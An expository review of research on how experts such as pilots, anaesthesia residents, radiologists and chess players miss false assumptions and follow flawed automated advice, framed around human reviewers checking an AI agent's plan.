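A heart operation that Woods investigated with the anaesthetist Richard Cook and others comes close to the first pattern. To lower the patient's high blood pressure, the team started a device that controls the flow of a drug. The device sounded an alarm because a valve in the tube was closed. A doctor opened the valve and restarted the device, but it soon gave the same alarm, which apparently meant that no drug was flowing. In fact, a mistake in the assembly was letting the drug run freely, and the sensor could not detect separate drops in the continuous stream. The patient's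 blood pressure fell and the doctors switched the device off, which cut the power but left the tube open.

The doctors then searched for the cause of the low pressure but passed over the device, because it was off and they assumed that no drug was flowing. They were fairly experienced with it, and almost everything they could see supported their assumption. The alarm messages suggested the same, and a metal shield hid the emptying bag. They looked at the bags only when somebody went to hang a new one. By then they had treated the low pressure with the right drugs, still unaware that their assumption was false. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

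Klein and colleagues report that newcomers to an emergency, who had not shared the team's earlier assessment, often diagnosed the problem correctly. They also suggest that fixation may be more common among experts, who are better able to explain away inconvenient data. If this is right, a second reviewer is probably most useful when she examines the system before hearing the first reviewer's conclusion.

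### Carrying on with a plan

A plan continuation error is carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to make it wrong. The NASA researchers Judith Orasanu and Lynne Martin described this error in 1998, after studying decision errors in airline accidents. In many of these, the pilots had failed to break off a landing. Orasanu and Martin argued that changing a plan takes extra effort, because the crew has to recognise that the situation has changed and work out a new plan. Crews who have come through similar risks before also expect to do so again.

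Also at NASA, Dismukes (2009), in *Human Error or System Error*, calls this tendency plan continuation bias and argues that experts in all fields are vulnerable to it. His main example is American Airlines Flight 1420, which left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, at about 22:40 on 1 June 1999, more than two hours late. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420*, lists 145 people aboard. The crew planned to land on the assumption that nearby thunderstorms would not reach the airport first, which was plausible initially.

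| Time | What the crew learned | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 22:54 | The airline's dispatcher reported storms to the left and right but a clear airport, and suggested hurrying | Judged from radar that the storms were about 15 miles from the airport and that there was time to land |
| 23:39 | The wind had shifted, and a wind-shear alert gave different winds at three points around the airport | Asked to land from the opposite direction, to line up better with the wind |
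| 23:44 | They lost sight of the airport | Asked for guidance to an instrument landing, with a tight turn; the route took them deeper into the storm |
| 23:47 | The wind was from 350 degrees at 30 knots, with gusts of 45 | Read the direction back as 30 degrees, which the controller didn't correct |
| Shortly before 23:50 | They lost the runway, then saw it again just above the height at which they had to decide; the aircraft was badly aligned and its rate of descent was wrong | Landed |

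The aircraft touched down at 23:50:20. In the rush, the first officer had forgotten to arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that rise after landing and help the brakes grip. The captain had not noticed, and the spoilers stayed down. The aircraft veered left and right, ran off the end of the runway and hit a steel structure 24 seconds after touchdown. The crash killed the captain and ten passengers, according to *McDonnell Douglas MD-82*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

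The crew heard the wind reports and responded each time by adjusting the landing. They discussed whether the wind was within legal limits, but never whether to abandon the approach. In the army's bus experiment, most participants likewise saw that something was wrong, but few questioned the assumption behind it.

The misread wind direction made the landing look much safer than it was. The runway pointed roughly 40 degrees east of north, so a 45-knot gust from 350 degrees would produce a crosswind of about 34 knots (45 × sin 50°). The same gust from 30 degrees would produce a crosswind of only about 8 knots (45 × sin 10°), well within the limit.

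Dismukes lists several likely reasons why crews stick with such plans. Crews commonly weave between storms and land safely, so they expect it to work. The evidence on Flight 1420 also came in pieces. The wind-shear alert alone contained nine items, more than most people can hold in mind, and the turn to the new approach pointed the aircraft's radar away from the airport for seven minutes. The crew had been awake for 16 hours, and every adjustment added work and left less time to think about the plan as a whole. Abandoning the approach also became harder as the reasons for doing so grew stronger. At 23:39 the crew could still have waited or gone elsewhere, but by the last minute, breaking off the landing would also have taken them through the thunderstorm.

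Plan continuation explains only part of the accident. In *Attempted Landing in Bad Weather, Failure to Deploy Spoilers Cited as Causes*, the NTSB named two probable causes: the crew did not break off the approach when severe storms moved in, and they did not make sure that the spoilers deployed. In *American Airlines Response To NTSB Conclusions In Flight 1420 Accident*, published by Breaking Travel News, the airline said the investigators considered the spoilers the biggest factor in the aircraft's failure to stop. If the spoilers had deployed, the same decision to continue might have led to a rough but safe landing and no investigation.

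### The second pilot as a reviewer

In an airliner, the pilot who isn't flying acts as a reviewer, who has to monitor the one who is and challenge mistakes. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) shows how this monitoring failed in 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 (officially, one was an "incident"). The larger US airlines had 293 accidents in that period. The NTSB carried out major investigations of 75 and found that the crew had caused or contributed to these 37.

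The NTSB identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents, with between 3 and 19 in each. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, and 31 accidents included at least one such failure. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70. In 53 cases, the unchallenged error was one that the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident. The other 232 errors were the original mistakes, and how often monitoring pilots left them unchallenged varied widely.

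| Type of mistake | Number | Recorded as unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 (15%) |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 (20%) |
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 (55%) |
| Situational awareness, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| All other types | 43 | 9 (21%) |

The percentages are minimums because the NTSB recorded a failure to challenge only where it had enough evidence, and sometimes recorded just one such failure for several similar mistakes made close together. Even so, the difference between tactical decisions and procedures is large. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors were omissions, in which somebody failed to act when action was needed. The most common tactical error was failing to break off an unstable approach, as on Flight 1420.

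The NTSB suggests that omissions are hard to challenge because nothing happens to draw attention to the error. The captain may have seconds or minutes to act, so the first officer keeps waiting for the captain to correct it. Questioning a decision can also seem like questioning the captain's authority, whereas a forgotten switch is clearly an error.

The investigators could not tell which monitoring pilots had noticed nothing and which had noticed a problem but kept quiet. Pilots who noticed nothing would have failed at one of the first four steps in catching a problem, while those who kept quiet would have failed at the last, so the two groups would need different help. The NTSB writes that an error of perception or reasoning "rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage".

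Time pressure and tiredness may have contributed. Of the 31 flights with known schedules, 55% were running late, compared with at most 35% in a sample of ordinary flights. Six crews who had been awake for an average of more than 13 hours made about 12.2 errors each, compared with 8.7 for six crews who had been awake for about five hours. The difference came almost entirely from omissions. But the tired crews all flew in the afternoon, evening or night, and twelve crews are too few to separate the effects of tiredness from those of the time of day.

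### What the records leave out

Interviews favour memorable successes, such as the day an expert noticed a sick baby, because experts can't describe false assumptions they never discovered. Accident files have the opposite bias, since they contain only the failures that ended badly. Dismukes cites an analysis of 16,000 airline approaches in which about 1% of the aircraft, or roughly 160, arrived too fast or too high and still landed from an unstable approach. Accident files would omit the landings that ended safely.

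So neither kind of record can give a detection rate. Suppose captains make 10,000 serious decision errors, a challenge always prevents a crash, and one in 100 unchallenged errors leads to a crash. Then 10 flights crash if first officers challenge 90% of the errors, and 50 crash if they challenge only half. In both cases, every accident file contains a failure to challenge, so an investigator who reads only the files can't tell good monitors from poor ones.

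Hindsight creates another problem, because an investigator who knows the outcome also knows which cues mattered. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook argue that supposed human error often turns out, on closer study, to result from a combination of factors. In one of their examples, the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant in 1796 because their observations disagreed. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and identified systematic reasons for such differences.

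A nurse in the problem-detection study thought that a pale, sweating, shaky newborn had low blood sugar, but a test strip gave a reading between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 would have been critical. She repeated the test several times, suspected the strips and her own technique, and finally asked for a laboratory test, which gave 25. If the laboratory had found a normal level, her behaviour would have looked like "this and nothing else" fixation. She differed from a fixated person partly because she was right, but also because she asked for a test that could have proved her wrong.

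The interviews and accident files suggest that experience can help people recognise what evidence means, but doesn't make them reliable at detecting false assumptions. Experts can spot a false assumption from a cue that a beginner sees and misreads, yet trained crews have carried on with a plan after hearing the evidence against it. On Flight 1420 and in the intensive care unit, people had important evidence in front of them, and the result depended on whether they changed their minds about what it meant and acted in time.

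But these people could examine the situation for themselves. Neither the interviews nor the accident records include anyone in the position of a reviewer who sees only an agent's trace.

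## Simulator and laboratory tests of experts working without machine advice

In a simulator or laboratory, the investigator knows which belief is false and when the evidence against it appears. She also records the people who noticed nothing, whom interviews leave out, so she can calculate a detection rate.

Someone who trusts expert reviewers might be assuming that experts detect more failures than novices, that they detect most failures, or that they know when they have missed one. One of these assumptions can be true when another is false. For example, a reviewer who catches 30% of failures when a beginner catches 10% still misses most of them. That would matter less if she could tell which cases she had probably got wrong, because she could pass those to somebody else.

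### How often trained people find the failure

*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) analyses an experiment that Rudolph ran with 39 advanced anaesthesia residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Each resident worked in a fully equipped and staffed operating room, where a computer-controlled mannequin represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen began to fall because the bellows that breathed for her were not getting enough air into her lungs.

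The cause of this was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, a problem that anaesthetists learn about in training. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could also have been the cause, but there was evidence against all three. A resident who treated the patient for asthma was assuming that the tube was clear. Treating the wrong cause brought no lasting improvement, which gave the resident another reason to doubt the diagnosis.

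Nine residents (23%) diagnosed the blockage, and seven (18%) fixed the breathing problem. Rudolph tracked their reasoning from what they said as they worked, and reviewed the video with them afterwards. She sorted the residents into four groups. The middle three columns of the table are averages per resident.

| Group | Residents | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Fixed the problem |
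|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The stalled residents could hardly think of a diagnosis. The fixated ones quickly chose a plausible but wrong one, and kept returning to it and repeating the same treatment step. The vagabonding residents, the largest group, considered more alternatives than the successful ones did, although earlier researchers had generally concluded that considering more alternatives is how people avoid fixation. They jumped from one diagnosis to the next without doing enough to rule any of them out, much like the "everything but that" pattern in real emergencies.

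The adaptive residents worked through several steps of a standard treatment procedure. Each step also tested the diagnosis, because the patient's response was new evidence. An engineer who lists six ways a migration could fail is likewise no safer until she checks some of them. Rudolph sorted the residents by their behaviour, so the differences in behaviour between the groups are partly a result of the sorting. The overall count of nine correct diagnoses doesn't depend on how the residents were sorted.

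Morrison and colleagues also built a computer model of the process. In the model, the more plausible a doctor finds her leading diagnosis, the less weight she gives to new cues, which makes the diagnosis seem more plausible still. If nothing interrupts this loop, she becomes fixated. But the researchers conclude that such loops are also essential to solving the problem, presumably because a doctor needs some confidence in a diagnosis to finish testing it. They designed the model to reproduce Rudolph's four groups, so its match with them isn't independent evidence that doctors think this way.

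Anaesthetists did poorly in other simulated emergencies. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), only 40% of participants correctly diagnosed a severe allergic reaction, and 63% made fixation errors or failed to revise a plan when the cues didn't fit it. Those who gathered more information about the reaction diagnosed it correctly more often. Gathering information may have helped them, or better doctors may gather more of it.

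The kind of evidence also matters. In *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*, Jones and Endsley (2000) used a realistic simulation of air traffic control to study what corrects a wrong picture of the traffic when people see the relevant facts but misunderstand them. *Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control* (Jones, 1997) appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment. In that account, the controllers received false information and then cues that pointed to the error.

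Cues that were bizarre given a controller's mental picture of the situation affected that picture more than irrelevant cues did. Jones and Endsley had also predicted that an unexpected event would have more effect than the absence of an expected one, but they found no difference. A missing event can therefore be a useful cue, as it was for the cruiser commander who noticed that no other ship had reported the missile. But neither kind of cue reliably corrected controllers' errors, and Jones stresses how hard such errors are to prevent.

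People can also miss a problem because they are looking for something else. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while focused on a task. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the game.

In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe ran a similar test, asking 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, and that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

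In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) repeated the gorilla test with real disease, which radiologists do need to find. They asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to mark lung nodules in a series of chest scans. The final scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the radiologists (66%) missed the mass and 15 (30%) missed the lymph nodes. On average, they found only 58% of the nodules they were looking for.

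Williams and colleagues then gave the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a list of possible findings that included a breast mass. Only one of them (3%) missed it. The mass was therefore easy for a radiologist to see, and most of the first group had missed it because their task was narrow. The second group, though, had the correct answer on their list. A checklist item about whether the backup finished should help the engineer in the same way, but only if the checklist's author has thought of the backup.

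Hults and colleagues describe two experiments in which the demands of the main task affected what surgeons noticed. In one, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained two unexpected problems. Of those using a standard display, 12 of 17 noticed at least one problem. Those whose display also outlined the anatomy steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either problem. In the other experiment, surgeons watched a video of an operation with a swab left at the edge of the picture. Among those who only watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who also had to count the movements of two instruments.

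Most of the anaesthesia residents and most of the first group of radiologists missed the main problem, so these experiments don't support the claim that experts detect most failures. But the residents were still in training, and a skilled enough expert may do much better.

### Whether experts find more than novices

Chess is useful for studying expertise because players have numerical ratings, with an average of about 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, showed 34 strong players a position and asked them to find the shortest win, with no time limit. The position had a five-move win called smothered mate, which every good player knows, and a less familiar three-move win. All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win.

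The researchers also moved one piece to make a version in which only the three-move win was possible. They gave this version to the players who had missed that win and to 24 weaker players.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the three-move win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
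| International masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. With the familiar win to distract them, the experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who didn't have that distraction. But the stronger experts resisted the effect much better than the weaker ones.

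The candidate masters searched for a shorter win for a median of only eight seconds before settling on the familiar one. When the familiar win was gone, they took two minutes on average to find the shorter one. The two times are not strictly comparable, but the players seem to have stopped looking early because they already had a good answer. The grandmasters found the shorter win after a median of seven seconds, so they didn't search for longer than the candidate masters.

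More time might not have helped much either. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes a later experiment in which the same team tracked players' eyes. The players said they were searching for alternatives but kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar solution. An engineer may likewise believe she is checking a whole plan while she keeps rereading the part she already understands.

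Overlooking a faster win does no harm, because the slower one still wins. Bilalić and colleagues came closer to testing a critical assumption in another experiment, with 12 specialists in a particular line of play. In the first position, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, which ruled the plan out, and all 12 players recognised this. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square, but a knight had also moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters realised this within the ten minutes allowed, but none of the seven weaker players did. Most of the players thought of the plan but dismissed it because they still believed the bishop ruled it out, as it had a few minutes earlier.

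A further experiment used more ordinary positions and 36 other players. Grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% of the time and candidate masters 35% of the time. Stronger players were also better at revising their first idea. In three of the four positions, some players saw the best move immediately. When they didn't, grandmasters and international masters still found it later in 11 of 12 cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

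In the remaining position, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13% of the candidate masters found the right move. Sheridan and Reingold got a more encouraging result with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. None of the experts chose a familiar move when it was a blunder, and most of the club players avoided it too. But when the familiar move was good and another was better, 8 of the 17 players in each group chose the familiar one. The blunders were probably easier to spot in these positions than in the earlier one. Experts seem to have the most trouble when their first idea works fairly well or when its flaw is hard to see.

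Stronger chess players find more problems within the task they are working on. The evidence that expertise helps people notice things they weren't asked to look for is much weaker. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 samples with 1,153 people in total and found that 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, compared with 62% of novices. The experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times the novices' odds, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so experts could have a clear advantage or a slight disadvantage. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference.

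The average conceals large differences between studies, as some of their examples show.

| Groups compared | What was unexpected | More experienced people who noticed | Less experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers and trainees | A pistol on the dashboard in a simulated traffic stop | 50 of 75 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| People with advanced life-support training and people with basic or no training | A disconnected oxygen supply in a video of a resuscitation | 13 of 43 (30%) | 11 of 56 (20%) |
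| Anaesthetists and medical students | Head movements and a leaking catheter in a video of an operation (average of the two) | 10 of 31 (32%) | 28 of 46 (61%) |
| Nurses with at least two years on a ward and nurses with less | Signs that a simulated patient was deteriorating | 10 of 21 (48%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |

The police study is one of the larger ones and the best evidence here that experience can help. But a third of the officers missed a gun in plain view, even though they averaged 12 years on patrol and had good reason to watch for weapons at a traffic stop.

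*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) suggests why experts sometimes notice less than novices. The researchers asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. For half of each group, the last pair contained a large gorilla made of thickened ridges. Analysts learn to ignore such thickening because it usually means only that the finger pressed harder. Two of the 20 analysts shown the gorilla (10%) noticed it, compared with nine of the 20 novices (45%). Yet the analysts judged 93% of all pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the novices, and spent about twice as long as the novices on the last pair.

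Robson and Tangen take this as a sign of skill, since the gorilla had nothing to do with whether the prints matched. The result is also somewhat fragile, because the difference between the groups was not significant when the researchers counted only people who mentioned the gorilla before any follow-up questions. Even if ignoring irrelevant details is a skill, it could hurt an engineer who has learned that a certain backup warning is nearly always harmless. She may stop noticing a warning that a new colleague would ask about.

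Among people who already know the task, more years of experience may help little. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the trainees averaged about 4 years of experience and the fully qualified radiologists about 21, but years of experience didn't predict who found the breast mass. The data were about 3.4 times as likely if experience made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it made none.

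Hults and colleagues describe a much larger survey in which 699 anaesthetists and residents assessed five patients before surgery. The last patient's chest X-ray contained a gorilla's head. Only 34 people (4.9%) reported it: 4.2% of the anaesthetists and 7.2% of the residents. These percentages are imprecise because so few people reported the gorilla, but they give no sign that experience helped.

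### Whether experts know when they have missed something

The chess experiments are the best evidence on this claim. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 other experts both wins in the first position and asked what percentage of players would find the shorter one. On average, they guessed 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. Their guesses were closer for the ordinary positions, but they still expected 73% of candidate masters to find the best moves, and only 35% did.

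These experts were judging other players and had already seen the answer, which probably made it look easier to find. Similarly, a manager who adds an approval step after an accident knows that the backup failed, so she may greatly overestimate how many engineers would have noticed.

Players also misjudged their own performance. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes a test in which all the players insisted, after an average of 37 seconds, that the smothered mate was the fastest win. They were shocked to learn that there was a faster one. One said it must have been a different problem, because he would have noticed such a simple solution.

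The evidence so far counts against the claim that experts know when they have missed a failure, and it fits Kahneman and Klein's view that a mistaken intuition feels much like a sound one. That evidence is still thin, because a few players' reactions don't measure how confidence differs between hits and misses. A better test would ask every participant how likely they are to have missed something. If the claim is true, those who missed the failure should give higher estimates than those who found it.

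### What simulators leave out

People in an experiment have reason to expect a trick. Bilalić and colleagues suspect that this made their players more wary than usual, which may be one reason they all looked for a second solution. An engineer who has approved 200 sound plans in a row has less reason to look for a flaw in the next one. Hults and colleagues note that people tend to miss rare targets even when they know one might appear, so detection rates at work could be lower than in a simulator.

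Other features of experiments make detection harder than it is at work. The radiologists who missed the breast mass used a laptop and had no information about the patient, and the fingerprint analysts couldn't enlarge or rotate the prints. Researchers also choose how hard the task is. Robson and Tangen adjusted their gorillas in a pilot study until about half the participants noticed them. A detection rate from one experiment therefore can't be applied directly to another job, but comparing two groups who saw the same material is more informative.

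We can also learn little about false alarms from simulated emergencies. Every patient in Rudolph's experiment had a blocked tube, so a doctor who suspected a blocked tube in every patient would have been right every time. In a hospital, she would waste time on many patients whose tubes were clear.

An experiment on inattentional blindness can test each person only once, because afterwards they know to look for something odd. A result in which 34% of radiologists find a breast mass could therefore mean that a third of them reliably notice such things, or that each of them notices about a third of the time. In the first case, a hospital could select the observant ones. But Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects, so selecting people with such tests probably wouldn't help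 much. They suggest adding a second reviewer with a different task, who would be looking for the object that the first reviewer doesn't expect.

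## Experiments with machine advice that rests on a false assumption

The residents, radiologists and chess players in these experiments had to form their own view of the problem, but a reviewer of an AI agent's plan starts from the agent's view. The closest older tests of this situation come from aviation, where researchers have studied since the early 1990s what pilots do when a computer offers them advice that is sensible except for one false or doubtful assumption.

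### A flight planner that trusted the forecast

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a test of 30 airline pilots using a program for rerouting flights in the air. Crews often have to do this because storms move and airports close. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and 1,800 of military flying. After training, each pilot worked through four cases while thinking aloud. One screen showed a map with storms, winds and possible routes, and the other gave the fuel, time and turbulence for each plan.

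The researchers knew that the program had a weakness, which was that it treated the weather forecast as fact when it searched for a route. The critical assumption was therefore that the storms would be where the forecast put them. Pilots know not to rely on that. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), an early report on the same project, quotes a pilot who asked of a forecast, "Where did this idea of the forecast come from and how reliable is it?"

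The researchers randomly gave ten pilots each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew routes on the map, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **On request:** the pilot could also set limits on rain and turbulence and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the pilot had all these tools, but the computer showed a route of its own at the start, with the limits set to no rain and no turbulence.

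The third case tested whether the pilots would use what they knew about forecasts. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio was two minutes out, with thunderstorms scattered across a large area ahead. The tallest rose to 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not fly above 33,000. The automatic version proposed an eastern route that ran between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are known to be changeable, so the two could have merged and closed the gap. The computer would produce a more reasonable western route if the pilot allowed light rain and light turbulence.

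The pilots in the automatic group were told that the suggested route met the limits of no rain and no turbulence, and that they could reject it. Nobody told them that it met those limits only if the forecast was right.

| In the third case, pilots who | Sketching (10) | On request (10) | Automatic (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
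| Looked at the storm radar | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Looked at the weather fronts | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Looked at the winds | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A longer NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this compares four pilots with one. If five of those 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they had, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the same group about 30% of the time. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the early suggestion did any harm.

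The first case gives stronger evidence that the route-finding tool changed what pilots did. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms. In each group that had the tool, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, only two chose that one, and six stayed farther north. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Every route was acceptable, but the sketching pilots were allowing for the forecast to be wrong, and most of the others were not.

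*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith and colleagues (1997) considered both groups together in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's work on a problem affects how she assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence her towards a poor decision.

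Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. All the pilots were experienced, so the study can't show how beginners would have done. But it gives no sign that choosing the most senior pilots as reviewers would have avoided the problem.

### Why pilots accepted a route they thought was poor

The pilots could recognise what was wrong with the eastern route. After the four cases, the researchers asked them to evaluate all the possible routes, including any they had not explored. According to Smith and McCoy, the four pilots in the automatic group who had chosen the eastern route now judged it a very poor choice. Being asked may have made them suspect that something was wrong, but they could not have learned from the question how Texas storms behave.

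One of these pilots compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He then checked the weather and sketched a western route. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet along the last third of it, so he rejected the western route and took the computer's. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western one.

Several others in his group reasoned the same way. They rejected the western route for a single fault and saw no other plausible alternative, so they took the eastern route by default. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. A person using it drops an option as soon as it fails on one criterion, without weighing its faults against those of the other options. The pilots used the forecast to find fault with the western route, which was their own idea, but did not ask what would happen on the computer's eastern route if the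 forecast was wrong.

People can make this mistake without a computer's suggestion. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, picking whichever next point looked farthest from a storm. He never compared the whole route with a western one, and in the debriefing he too said that the western route was clearly better. Another sketching pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

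Sketching had drawbacks in easier cases as well. In the second case, the computer correctly recommended going north of a storm, where the winds were favourable. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north. An airline that took the suggestions away would probably waste fuel on many ordinary days to avoid an occasional dangerous route.

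Smith and McCoy therefore argue that "keep the person in the loop" is too vague to guide a design. Designers can't foresee every situation and sometimes simplify the problem to save time or money, but the people who use their systems are fallible too. Layton and colleagues admit that they made such a mistake themselves. They had built the third case around the program's failure to allow for uncertainty in forecasts, but they did not foresee that the same weakness would matter in the first case, where they overlooked the uncertainty in the weather much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

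### Looking less or judging differently

A suggestion could lead a reviewer to miss a failure in two ways. She might monitor less, which makes her more likely to fail at one of the first three of the five steps and never see the evidence against the plan. Or she might see the evidence but weigh it differently because she already has a recommendation in mind, which makes her more likely to fail at the fourth step, recognising what the evidence means. Making the engineer open the backup log therefore helps only if she then reads it correctly.

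The third flight-planning case mostly supports the second explanation. The automatic group looked at about as many kinds of weather information as the sketching group, and every pilot in the study looked at the storm radar. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route, compared with five of the sketching pilots. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted, since the automatic group started with one route already drawn and had to add only one more. Even so, most of these pilots looked for an alternative to the suggested route, and four of them still chose the poor route.

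In the first case, some of the difference came from what the pilots saw. The sketching pilots had to choose every leg of the route. When deciding whether to turn towards the destination or keep going north, they zoomed in and saw how close the turn would take them to the storm. Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding tool, 18 viewed the computer's route on the national map and concluded that it looked fine. They had opened the same radar display as the sketching pilots but had not looked at the part that mattered. All the sketching pilots displayed the network of airways, from which they could have picked a different path, but only half of the automatic group did.

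A record of which screens a reviewer opened would show that the pilots had looked at the radar, but not what scale they used or what they were trying to find out. For the same reason, a log showing that the engineer opened the agent's plan and scrolled to the end is poor evidence that she checked the backup.

Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow a description because it does not explain how the design changed the pilots' thinking. In their account, only the pilots who drew a route leg by leg had a reason to look at the gap between the route and the storm, and seeing that gap made them think about the forecast. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of computer support for pilots, similarly describes recommendations as pushing pilots to reason backward from them instead of forward from their surroundings to a decision.

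### False alarms and missing alarms in the cockpit

Cockpit warnings offer a cleaner test than flight planning, in which pilots had to judge a route in uncertain weather. An experimenter can make a warning plainly false and leave the evidence against it on the instruments. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran a series of such experiments on automation bias. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's recommendation although better evidence contradicts it.

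In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same problems without it. Many of those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations, even though these contradicted their training and the fully reliable gauges.

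Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues showed airline pilots a message that an engine was on fire, while other indications were normal. The pilots typically shut the engine down anyway. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Inattention alone does not easily explain these false memories. A pilot who had only failed to check the other instruments could have said so, but these pilots remembered evidence that a real fire would have produced. The data/frame theory would predict something like this, since a frame leads people to expect certain facts. The false memories also mean that a reviewer's account of what she checked is unreliable evidence, even if she is honest.

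Flying experience did not protect the pilots. *Searching for Coherence in a Correspondence World*, an article on judgement in automated cockpits, suggests a reason. An experienced pilot can look out of the window and recognise when it "looks right" to start descending, while a novice has to combine calculations with what he sees. A pilot can't recognise a false fire message by eye in this way. He has to compare several readings and notice that they can't all be true, and years of judging descents by eye give him little practice at that.

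Adding a second pilot did not solve the problem either. When Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested professional crews in 2001, automation bias and false memories of the engine fire persisted in pairs, as they had in pilots flying alone. Both pilots read the same false message, so they were not independent checks on each other.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. In the 1998 study, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots feel more responsible. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for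 their flights that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

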